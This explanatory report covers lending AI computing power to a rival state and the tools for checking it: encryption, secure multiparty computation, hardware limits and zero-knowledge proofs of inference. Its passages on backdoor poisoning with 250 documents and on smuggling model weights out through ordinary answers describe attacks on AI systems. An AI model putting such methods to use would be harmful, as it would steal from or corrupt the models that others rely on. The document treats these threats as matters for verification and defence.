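# Sharing GPU Capacity with a Rival Country Through Encryption and Secure Enclaves

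## What it means to lend computing power to a rival

Lending computing power to a rival country means letting it run its artificial intelligence (AI) work on chips that another country supplies, within agreed limits and without exposing either side's secrets. The country that supplies the chips is the lender, and the country that uses them is the borrower. The host is whoever physically holds the machines, which may be the lender, the borrower or a third party. Companies routinely rent computing power across borders and rely on contracts to enforce the terms. Rival governments can rely on contracts much less, so researchers have looked for technical arrangements that could partly replace them. Some of these arrangements are mathematical, and others use sealed hardware. This report calls any such arrangement a box. A box keeps a computation secret from the host, limits what the machine can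 do, or both.

### Chips, models and keys

These chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images, and they suit AI because they carry out many simple multiplications at once. *2028* (2026), a paper on US-Chinese competition by Claude developer Anthropic, ranks access to such chips as the most important ingredient for developing AI. American companies develop the most capable ones.

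An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, has 671 billion of them. In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, a startup that develops ways to check what AI chips are doing, gives an estimate of 6 trillion for a recent frontier model. At one byte per weight, even that model would fit on one large hard drive.

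Training produces the weights. The machines run examples through the model, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error (these corrections are the gradients), apply the changes and repeat. Inference uses the finished model to answer questions and leaves the weights unchanged. Training needs far more network traffic, because copies of a model in training must keep exchanging gradients, while copies that answer customers have almost nothing to exchange. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that training needs traffic of roughly 100 gigabytes per second in and out of each group of machines, against about one megabyte per second for inference. On a cluster of two machines, they measured about one gigabyte per second for training and ten kilobytes for inference. The distinction is less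 clear in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by practising tasks, because much of that practice is itself inference, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out.

The subject relies on three ideas from cryptography. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can restore it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or build a second file that matches it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

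Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a machine normally has to decrypt the data to compute on it. Most of the difficulty of lending computing power arises because the decrypted data is then readable on equipment that the host controls.

Encryption and signatures also depend on certain mathematical problems staying hard, which is now less certain. According to an Axios report that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US National Security Agency that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is a particular concern for a borrower because a host can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later if the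 encryption is broken by then.

### Secrecy and constraint

A box may provide secrecy, meaning that the host learns nothing useful about the model, data or code that the machines are running. It may also enforce a constraint, which is an agreed limit on use, such as "inference only" or "no training run above a set size".

The borrower's need for secrecy conflicts with the lender's need to check how its machines are used. If the borrower's work were completely hidden from the host, the host would see only electricity going in and scrambled numbers coming out, and could not tell a customer-service chatbot from the training of a new military model. A host that could read every calculation could check compliance with any rule, but could also steal the model's weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a "transparency-security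 tradeoff" of this kind as most acute where even basic facts, such as a data centre's location or capacity, could reveal strategic information.

The conflict is only partial, because a rule usually concerns a few facts about a computation and the rest can stay secret. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds checking equipment, proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while weights, training data and customer data stay hidden. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a data centre could prove that a training run stayed within agreed technical limits without disclosing the figures themselves. Measuring network traffic is a cruder method, in which the host learns how many bytes moved but not what they contained.

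Traffic volume can separate training from inference, but it cannot show which model is running or what a customer asked it to do. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI), Cankaya expects coarse traffic totals to be insufficient against a government that cheats covertly. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Catching it requires examining the prompts and answers, which are among the things the borrower most wants to hide. A more detailed rule therefore requires the box to inspect more on the lender's behalf while still showing the lender almost nothing.

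### A loan of 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a lender provides 10,000 GPUs. The borrower may use them to serve one approved model, whose weights stay secret, but not for any training. In the basic version, the model belongs to the borrower, so the arrangement must prevent the lender from copying it.

The terms of the loan are deliberately specific so that someone can check them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how broad goals for governing AI can become concrete, verifiable claims. "Be responsible with these chips" is too vague to verify. Amodo's examples are close to the terms of the loan: that certain chips do only inference, and that the model they serve is a particular one that has passed certain tests.

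The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a procedure that would help a lender approve a model it is not allowed to see. Both sides first review the testing program. The borrower then enters its model and the lender enters its test questions, inside hardware meant to hide each input from the other party, and both learn only the result. (The Board adds that current hardware of this type is unlikely to withstand everything a state could do to it.) If the model passes, the borrower gives the lender a signed hash of its weights. The lender still doesn't know the weights, but it now has a fixed reference. The machines are running the approved model if the weights in use match that hash.

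However well the box is built, its limits apply only to the lent machines. A borrower that moves its customer traffic onto them frees a similar amount of its own capacity for training, and no device on the 10,000 GPUs would detect this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges the same limit for the chips it proposes, which give no information about data centres that lack them. The limits also don't cover copies of the approved model held elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes checking every use of a model as difficult, and keeping its weights at a small number of monitored sites as the most promising approach. A lender who cares about the rival's total training would therefore need a wider agreement that covers the borrower's own data centres, or would have to accept that the loan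 speeds the rival up somewhat.

### Three places to put the machines

The lender can keep the machines at its own site and let the borrower use them over a network. This is the easiest arrangement to control, because the lender can count the chips, restrict the cables between them and cut the power. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* favours renting out chips in US data centres over exporting them, arguing that renting could bring at least as much economic benefit while controlling the risks.

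This layout is weak on secrecy. The borrower must hide its weights, its code and its customers' prompts from a rival with physical access to the machines. A lender who cheats gets a copy of the model and can keep reading what the borrower's companies, and perhaps its ministries, ask it. The lender might also tamper with the model. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, given to a US congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) supposes that Chinese officials have read the American studies in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, meaning an input that sets off behaviour its owner never intended. Hiding the computation does not by itself prevent this kind of damage, so the borrower also needs some assurance that its work ran unaltered. A borrower who cheats gets training time it was not supposed to have, perhaps by passing off a training run as inference. The lender can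 switch the machines off when it notices, but the borrower keeps whatever model it has extracted by then.

If the lender ships the machines to the borrower's site, the borrower's physical control of them does much to protect its secrets, but the lender has to enforce a rule on equipment it can no longer touch. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), an early study of chips with built-in enforcement, lists limits that such chips might impose: a cap on the total calculations in a training run, a licence that must be current before a large computation can start, and a requirement that weights leave the chip only in encrypted form. A borrower who defeats these limits has 10,000 unrestricted GPUs for as long as the hardware works, and the lender has no practical way to get them back.

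The stakes are higher if the approved model belongs to the lender, as when a Chinese host serves an American model to Chinese customers. The weights then need protection from the borrower. Even a monitored connection to the outside may not be enough, because an attacker who controls an inference server can hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) set out to counter this threat in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that DeepSeek-R1 produces up to about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, all 10,000 GPUs together would emit up to 200 megabytes per second. If one percent of that stream carried hidden weights, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, at one byte per weight, would leak in roughly four days.

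The lender can cheat in this layout too. It could ship chips with a hidden function that leaks the borrower's data or disables the machines in a crisis. Cankaya advises each side to treat any digital chip it did not make as untrusted, even after inspection. A borrower who took that advice would hesitate to run anything sensitive on the lender's hardware.

**At a jointly controlled site.** The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and physically secure together. Neither side alone is the host, and each hides its secrets from the other and from any third country that provides the land. The lender could still cheat to get the weights, and the borrower to get unrestricted computing, but either would have to reach the machines while the other side's guards were watching. A cheater is more likely to bribe or coerce staff, or to plant a device during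 construction. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another. A third country that hosts the site could also side with one party or seize the machines for itself.

### Why a rental contract is not enough

Ordinary cloud customers also put their data on someone else's machines, often with no technical guarantee that the owner won't access it. They accept this because a provider caught reading customer data would lose business and face lawsuits. Very large deals rely on the same deterrents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, 50% more than in the example, though the US government has since tightened its rules on such arrangements elsewhere in Asia.

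A contract offers little protection when a state lends computing power to a rival. Cankaya's worst case assumes that each government works together with all its domestic companies, so the party that might break the contract also controls its home courts. Even if a court awarded damages, they would be a poor remedy, because the lender could still keep the model weights it had copied.

What remains is deterrence. Cankaya takes from cryptography the notion of a covert adversary, one who will cheat only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden. Such an adversary holds back when

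*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. If a check catches one violation in ten, the penalty must be worth more than ten times the gain. Frequent random checks raise *p*, and a box need not be perfect to be useful on this reasoning. The layouts differ in *C*, however. A lender with the machines on its own soil can punish a violation by ending the loan the same day, whereas a lender who has shipped them must find some other penalty. The formula also offers little against an adversary who no longer minds discovery, for instance at the outbreak of a war.

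### Why anyone would propose it

One motive for lending China computing power is to give it a reason to accept limits on AI. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not sign an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They rely on the threat of restricting trade, but their reasoning also leaves room for inducements. Any inducement would have to be acceptable to both governments. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parts of one well-known plan that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are those Washington would be least willing to concede. Lent capacity might be an easier concession, at least if the machines stay with the lender, because the borrower can use the chips and the lender can still withdraw them. It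 is far from clear whether Beijing would consider that generous enough.

The other motive arises under a pause on training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks of AI very small would require a slowdown of many years, which is longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement. Each country would then want proof that the other's data centres were not being used for training. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, thinks a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down until the tools for checking them are ready. Much useful work could continue once the centres were back on. In an example from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*,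 research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing, and serving customers takes up 51 percent. No chips need to change hands in this case, but the technical problem is nearly the same as in the second layout, because a country holds the machines and a rival wants evidence that they are running an existing model and not training a new one.

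## Computing on data that stays encrypted

In the basic version of the loan, the lender holds the machines and must not learn the borrower's model weights or its customers' prompts. Two techniques can keep these secret without relying on any property of the chips. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a host compute on data without decrypting it. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. Researchers have run language models with billions of weights under both, but so slowly that a loan of 10,000 GPUs would provide almost no usable computing capacity.

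### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Most current FHE schemes rely for their security on a problem called learning with errors. The secret key is a list of numbers. An attacker sees many equations, each giving a weighted sum of those numbers with known random weights. If the sums were exact, school algebra would recover the key. But each sum contains a small random error, or noise, and combining equations to eliminate the unknowns also combines the errors until they are large enough to hide the answer. Nobody has published an efficient way to solve this problem, even with a quantum computer.

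In a toy version, the key is the single number 347 and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. (An attacker could simply try all 1,000 keys. Real keys contain a thousand numbers or more.) To encrypt a digit *m*, the borrower picks a random number *a* and a small noise *e*, and computes

*b* = 347*a* + 100*m* + *e* (mod 1,000).

The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). Encrypting 2 with *a* = 512 and *e* = 3 gives *b* = 664 + 200 + 3 = 867, since 347 × 512 ends in 664. Encrypting 3 with *a* = 298 and *e* = 4 gives *b* = 406 + 300 + 4 = 710. The borrower decrypts by subtracting 347*a* from *b* and rounding to the nearest hundred. For the first pair, 867 − 664 = 203, which rounds to 200 and decrypts to 2.

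The host can add the two ciphertexts part by part without the key, which gives (810, 577). To decrypt the result, the borrower computes 347 × 810, which ends in 070, and subtracts 70 from 577 to get 507, which decodes to 5. The host has added 2 and 3 without learning either, and the noise has grown from 3 and 4 to 7. The host can just as easily multiply by a number it knows. Tripling both parts of the first ciphertext gives an encryption of 6 with noise 9.

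Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder. If *s* is the key, the hidden values are *b*₁ − *a*₁*s* and *b*₂ − *a*₂*s*, and their product is

*b*₁*b*₂ − (*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁)*s* + *a*₁*a*₂*s*².

The host can calculate all three coefficients, but the result has three parts, and decrypting it requires *s*². The borrower therefore supplies an evaluation key, which contains *s*² in encrypted form and lets the host convert the result back to two parts. The arithmetic also needs more digits, because the hidden values 203 and 304 multiply to 61,712. Dividing by 100 restores the original scale and leaves 617, which represents 6 with noise of 17. If the host multiplies by the encrypted 3 again and rescales, it gets about 1,876, which rounds to 19 instead of the correct 18.

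Two multiplications ruined the toy ciphertext, and a language model needs a great many in a row. Bootstrapping gets around this limit by replacing a noisy ciphertext with a fresh one. Decryption is a short calculation (multiply, subtract, round), so the host can do it under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key that the borrower provides. The result is a new ciphertext of the same number, with only the noise added by the bootstrapping. If that noise is low enough to allow at least one more multiplication, the host can keep computing indefinitely by bootstrapping again whenever the noise builds up.

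Work on language models mostly uses a scheme called CKKS, after the initials of its inventors, which treats noise as rounding error. A CKKS ciphertext has a limited supply of spare digits, which *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as levels. Each multiplication uses up one level, and bootstrapping restores them. With the settings in *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a ciphertext has at most 13 levels for useful work, while bootstrapping itself requires 15 multiplications in sequence. One CKKS ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers, and each operation applies to all of them at once, which offsets some of the added computation.

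### Why language models are awkward to encrypt

Current language models are transformers, which alternate large matrix multiplications with non-linear functions. Matrix multiplication consists of weighted sums and suits FHE fairly well. Softmax, which decides how much attention each token pays to the others, does not. It turns a list of scores *z* into positive shares that add up to one:

softmax(*z*)ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

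CKKS can only add and multiply, so it can only evaluate polynomials. The exponential and the division are not polynomials, so the host has to use approximations that hold over a limited range. For example, the cubic 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 approximates *e*ˣ well at *x* = 1, where it gives 2.67 and the true value is 2.72. At *x* = 10 it gives 228, while the true value is about 22,000. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who describe a system called THEMIS, cite a standard bound in which the degree sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the width of the range. Higher degrees require more multiplications and more bootstrapping.

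Much of the recent progress comes from keeping the range narrow. One method divides the scores by a power of two, applies the exponential to the smaller numbers, then repeatedly squares and renormalises the results to undo the division. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) handles the few extreme values that occur inside language models by rotating the model's internal vectors, so that a single large entry spreads over many. For example, a suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the range. Adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's answers unchanged.

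Yu and colleagues report that non-linear steps still take more than 70 percent of the time when a model generates text under encryption. They moved the division in softmax to a second encryption scheme that can look up values in a table. This cut the time for one softmax over 1,024 scores from 44 to 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. The approximations reduced output quality only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 1.6 percent on Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion weights.

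### Splitting a number between two parties

MPC replaces encryption with random shares. Suppose the borrower wants two servers to compute 3*x* + 4*y* without learning that *x* = 12 and *y* = 5. Working again with the last three digits, the borrower splits 12 into 700 and 312, and 5 into 45 and 960. The first server receives 700 and 45, and the second receives 312 and 960. Each number looks random by itself. Without exchanging messages, the first server computes 3 × 700 + 4 × 45 = 2,280 and keeps 280, and the second computes 3 × 312 + 4 × 960 = 4,776 and keeps 776. The borrower adds 280 and 776 to get 1,056, then drops the leading digit to get the right answer, 56.

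They do have to communicate when both factors are secret. The product (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂) contains the terms *x*₁*y*₂ and *x*₂*y*₁, and each of these needs one number from each server. The usual solution, which Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, describe among the building blocks of MPC, uses Beaver triples. Before the computation starts, the servers receive shares of two random numbers and their product, say *p* = 40, *q* = 7 and *r* = 280, which neither server knows. They then reveal to each other *x* − *p* = −28 and *y* − *q* = −2. These differences give nothing away because *p* and *q* are random. The product follows from

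*xy* = *r* + (*x* − *p*)*q* + (*y* − *q*)*p* + (*x* − *p*)(*y* − *q*) = 280 − 196 − 80 + 56 = 60,

and each server can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. Every multiplication uses up a fresh triple and an exchange of messages.

Non-linear functions usually take several exchanges between the servers. Even checking whether a hidden number is above a threshold depends on how digits carry when the two shares are added, which neither server can work out alone. Huang and colleagues assume a 70-millisecond delay over a wide-area connection, so a thousand successive exchanges would mean 70 seconds of waiting. A newer variant, function secret sharing, avoids many of the exchanges by preparing large one-time keys in advance.

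MPC also requires that the servers never pool their shares. A lender who ran both servers could add the shares together to recover the data, so at least one server has to be somewhere the lender cannot reach. The borrower would feel safest with that server at home. But each server performs its own full set of multiplications, so the borrower would need about as many machines of its own as it borrowed, which defeats much of the purpose of borrowing. A third country could run the second server instead, if the borrower trusted it not to give its shares to the lender.

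### What it costs now

The fastest FHE results, both for reading a prompt and for generating an answer, come from slides by Park and colleagues on a faster version of their system. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest timings for the H100, a data-centre GPU. For MPC, *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) gives timings for a two-server system on GPUs, and *From Models to Services* (2026) gives the figure for PUMA, the first MPC system to run a model with 7 billion weights.

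| Source | Technique | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | FHE | Read 128 tokens, Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | FHE | Read 128 tokens, Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | FHE | Generate one token, Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes |
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | FHE | Generate one token, Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 seconds |
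| Park and colleagues, later slides | FHE | Read 128 tokens, Llama model of similar size | Eight RTX 5090s | 15 seconds |
| Park and colleagues, later slides | FHE | Generate one token, same model | Eight RTX 5090s | 1 second |
| *From Models to Services*, on PUMA | MPC | Generate one token, 7-billion-weight model | Three servers | About 5 minutes |
| Ma and colleagues | MPC | Process 128 tokens, BERT-large | Two servers with GPUs | 3 seconds, after preparation |

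These rows are hard to compare. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems and found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs rested on the same assumptions. Park's system, for example, encrypts only the last 128 tokens of an input of up to 4,096 and leaves the rest readable. The slides with the one-second figure describe encrypting the whole pipeline as impractical. Partial encryption may be acceptable for a user who wants to hide one sensitive question, but a government worried about a rival host would probably want the whole conversation hidden. BERT-large is an old text-classification model with about 340 million weights, so its three-second result is weak evidence of how fast a modern chatbot would run.

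Running language models on encrypted data has quickly become faster. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt on one H100, and in November You and colleagues needed about a quarter of that time. The models run this way have grown much less. The largest in the survey by Das and colleagues has 13 billion weights, and they project that a model with 70 billion would take minutes to hours per token. DeepSeek-R1 is nearly ten times larger than that.

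Training is much further from practical use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FELID*, fine-tuned (adjusted with further training) a two-layer BERT-style model under FHE. One batch of 16 examples took 650 seconds, eight times faster than earlier work. At that pace a million batches would take about 20 years, and current language models have dozens of much larger layers. *HE-OFT* (2026) calls training under encryption impractical at the scale of the models it considers. In its method, participants train separately on unencrypted data and encrypt only the small adjustments they contribute. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) uses MPC to tune only a prompt, without changing the model's weights.

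### What would remain of 10,000 GPUs

*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 fully homomorphic encryption systems for language models, puts the slowdown compared with ordinary inference on the order of 10,000 times. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs running encrypted inference would do about as much work as one GPU running ordinary inference.

The newest timings lead to a similar estimate. A transformer performs about two operations per weight for each token it processes, so a 128-token prompt requires about 2 trillion operations on Llama-3-8B. At a realistic 400 trillion operations per second, an H100 working on unencrypted data finishes in about five milliseconds. The encrypted version takes 94.5 seconds, nearly 20,000 times as long. At that ratio, all the loaned GPUs together would process encrypted prompts about half as fast as one ordinary GPU processes unencrypted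 ones.

Working in groups of eight, 10,000 GPUs would generate 1,250 tokens per second in total, assuming each group takes one second per token and the lent chips are equal to Park's graphics cards. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's upper estimate for a single unencrypted GPU running DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, was 10,000 tokens per second. An ordinary GPU reaches such rates by serving many customers at once, and encrypted systems might also gain from this kind of batching. Even with a hundredfold improvement, though, the 10,000 GPUs would do the work of about a hundred ordinary ones.

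All of these FHE estimates are too optimistic for the loan in the example, because they assume that the host owns the model. The FHE systems in the table encrypt only the prompt and leave the weights unencrypted on the server. The borrower also needs to hide its weights from the lender, which turns every multiplication by a known weight into a multiplication of two ciphertexts. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes that operation as requiring substantially more computation. The encrypted weights would also take up much more memory. With 32,768 weights in each ciphertext of several megabytes, the weights of an 8-billion-weight model would grow from 16 gigabytes to roughly a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

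MPC can hide the weights by secret-sharing them as well, but communication limits its use. Ma and colleagues report about 2.4 gigabytes of traffic and 37 gigabytes of one-time keys for each BERT-large inference. If each of the 10,000 lent GPUs worked with a partner abroad and each pair took three seconds per inference, the two sites would exchange about 8 terabytes per second. That is about 160 times the capacity of the fastest commercial connection that Huang and colleagues consider. The sites would also use more than 120 terabytes of new keys every second.

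Hardware built for FHE could make it faster, but Huang and colleagues knew of no such accelerator on the market. They still expect FHE to gain on MPC because computing power usually improves faster than networks. For now, a country that wants to use most of the capacity it borrows has to consider secure enclaves, which run far faster because they decrypt data inside the chip, but which require the country to trust the hardware.

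FHE may already be fast enough for small but sensitive jobs, such as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's procedure in which a lender tests a model it is not allowed to see. The borrower could keep its weights unencrypted on its own machine while the lender sends encrypted questions, an arrangement that existing systems support. At 94.5 seconds each, 1,000 short multiple-choice questions to an 8-billion-weight model would take one H100 about 26 hours. The lender would still need evidence that the borrower had run the right model.

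### What encryption leaves open

That need for evidence arises wherever a country uses FHE, because encryption does not make the host compute correctly. In the toy example, a host that adds 100 to the second part of (810, 577) changes the borrower's answer from 5 to 6 without knowing either number. A lender could also save money by skipping some of the model's layers or substituting a cheaper model. Fan and colleagues exclude such behaviour from their security claims, assuming that the server may try to learn the data but will follow its instructions. Das and colleagues found that most systems make the same assumption, which is a weak one to make about a rival state.

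Cheating can also threaten secrecy. Suppose the host already knows that a ciphertext contains 5, and adds small amounts to its second part while watching how the borrower reacts. In the toy example, the answer changes from 5 to 6 when the host has added 43, which reveals that the noise was 7 and gives the host an exact equation for the key. A careful borrower would therefore check results before acting on them in any way the host could observe, and would treat repeated errors as a possible attack.

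The lender also cannot check most constraints with encryption alone. Under FHE the host carries out every operation itself, so it knows their number and order. It can cap the total, and it will usually recognise the structure of the model. Das and colleagues list sequence length, token count and traffic volume among the details that may still leak. But the host cannot see the values it is computing on. It cannot compare encrypted weights with the signed hash of the approved model, or tell whether an encrypted prompt concerns tax forms or missiles. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data, could in principle fill this gap, but they would require more computation.

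If the machines are at the borrower's site, FHE does not constrain the borrower, which can load an unencrypted program and use the chips at full speed. FHE could still protect a model that belongs to the lender, but the answers would then need a decryption procedure that neither side controls alone. *HE-OFT* splits the secret key across the parties, and a quorum of them re-encrypts each answer so that only the person who asked can read it. A lender with a share of such a key could count the answers and stop cooperating when the borrower reached an agreed limit. That limit would apply to the lender's model but not to any other use of the chips.

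When the lender hosts the machines, FHE's main attraction is that physical possession gives the lender no advantage. The borrower generates the secret key at home and decrypts the answers there. Everything that reaches the lender's site, including the evaluation keys, is encrypted, so a lender who opens a chip or taps its memory finds only ciphertexts. This protection holds only while the secret key stays away from the lender's site. If the borrower decrypted answers on a server next to the lent GPUs, for speed or convenience, it would need to defend that server physically. With MPC, an attacker who opens one server gets only one set of random shares and has to reach the other server as well to recover the data.

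Computing on encrypted data shifts the risk from the hardware to the mathematics. *Cachemir* (2026), like most work in the field, uses settings with 128-bit security, so the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer could perform. That figure accounts only for attacks known today. A flaw in an enclave typically exposes data processed after the attacker gets in, and the owner can switch the machine off. But a better algorithm for learning with errors would expose every ciphertext the lender had ever stored, including the borrower's weights, and the borrower might never find out. How much this matters depends on how long the data must stay secret. A commercial model's weights may be obsolete within a few years, whereas a ministry's prompts could stay sensitive for much longer.

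## Proving that a hidden computation obeyed the rules

If the 10,000 lent GPUs are at the borrower's site, the lender needs evidence that they run the approved model, and the borrower wants to provide it without revealing the weights or its customers' conversations. A mathematical proof can do this without any trusted machine, but it takes a lot of computation. Rerunning a sample of the work on another machine and comparing the results takes much less, but it exposes that work to whoever controls the other machine. With either method, the borrower must first commit to exactly what it is making claims about.

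### Commitments

A commitment is a short number that a party hands over to bind itself to data it may later have to prove something about. For example, the signed hash of the approved model's weights prevents the borrower from swapping in other weights afterwards.

A plain hash doesn't hide data that someone can guess. A lender that suspects the borrower is serving DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, can hash the public file and compare the result with the borrower's hash. It can test guesses about a short prompt in the same way. The borrower prevents this by adding a long secret random number to the data before hashing.

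One hash can also commit the borrower to a log of a million answers. The borrower builds a Merkle tree by hashing each answer, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. To reveal one answer while keeping the others hidden, the borrower sends it with the 20 neighbouring hashes on its path to the top, and the lender recomputes the path.

A commitment fixes what the borrower promised to run, but gives no evidence of what the GPUs actually ran.

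### What a zkSNARK proves

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) calls the two parties to a zero-knowledge proof the prover and the verifier. Here the borrower is the prover and the lender is the verifier. The borrower proves, roughly, that it knows weights that match a given commitment, and that the agreed type of model, running with those weights on a given prompt, produces a given answer.

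The usual tool is a zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). "Succinct" means that checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends one file and the verifier never has to reply.

To make the proof, the borrower first runs the model and records every intermediate result. Each result must follow from earlier ones by a simple rule. In a matrix multiplication, the rule is a weighted sum. For rounding 617 to 6 hundreds, the borrower can show that 617 = 6 × 100 + 17 and that the remainder is small enough. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which converts a DeepSeek model into provable form, has rules for matrix multiplication, softmax, normalisation and another non-linear function. *NANOZK* gives each layer of the model its own proof.

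The borrower then commits to the whole record and shows that the rules hold. Much of the saving comes from a method called sumcheck, which lets the verifier confirm a long sum without adding it up. Suppose a layer has the weights 2, 1, 3 and 4 and receives four ones as input, so its output should be 10. The borrower writes the weights as a formula,

*w*(*x*, *y*) = 2 + *x* − *y* + 2*xy*,

which gives 2 at (0, 0), 1 at (0, 1), 3 at (1, 0) and 4 at (1, 1). The lender doesn't know the formula, but the borrower has committed to it. The check then runs as follows:

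1. The borrower adds up the formula over *y* only and sends the result, 3 + 4*x*. The lender puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 3 + 7 = 10, as claimed.
2. The lender picks a random number for *x*, say 5, which gives 23. The borrower sends *w*(5, *y*) = 7 + 9*y*. The lender puts in 0 and 1 and gets 7 + 16 = 23.
3. The lender picks a random *y*, say 3, which gives 34. It now needs a single fact about the weights, that *w*(5, 3) = 34, and checks this against the commitment.

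A borrower who claimed an output of 11 would have to send a false line in the first step, perhaps 3 + 5*x*. At *x* = 5 that gives 28 instead of 23, so the borrower must lie again in the next step, and the last value won't match the commitment. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the lie goes undetected only if the lender picks that point. Real systems choose from so many numbers that this practically never happens. A sum over a million weights takes only 20 rounds. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports about 2,000 sumchecks per inference for one recent system.

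Two refinements turn this exchange into a zkSNARK. The lender can learn from the line 3 + 4*x* that the first two weights add up to 3, so the borrower masks its messages with random numbers that cancel out in the checks. The borrower also replaces the lender's random choices with hashes of everything it has sent so far, a technique called Fiat–Shamir. It can't know the next hash until it has fixed its previous message, so the lender no longer needs to take part.

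### FlashProve

The most capable published system is FlashProve, an open-source prototype from November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so each step uses about 17 billion weights. The proof covers only the experts that ran. It also shows that the model selected the correct experts, without revealing which they were, according to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a detailed account of the technical report.

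Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 then proves a batch of 24 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, in just under four minutes. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary 24-thread processor checks it in 17 seconds. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the proofs rely on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers.

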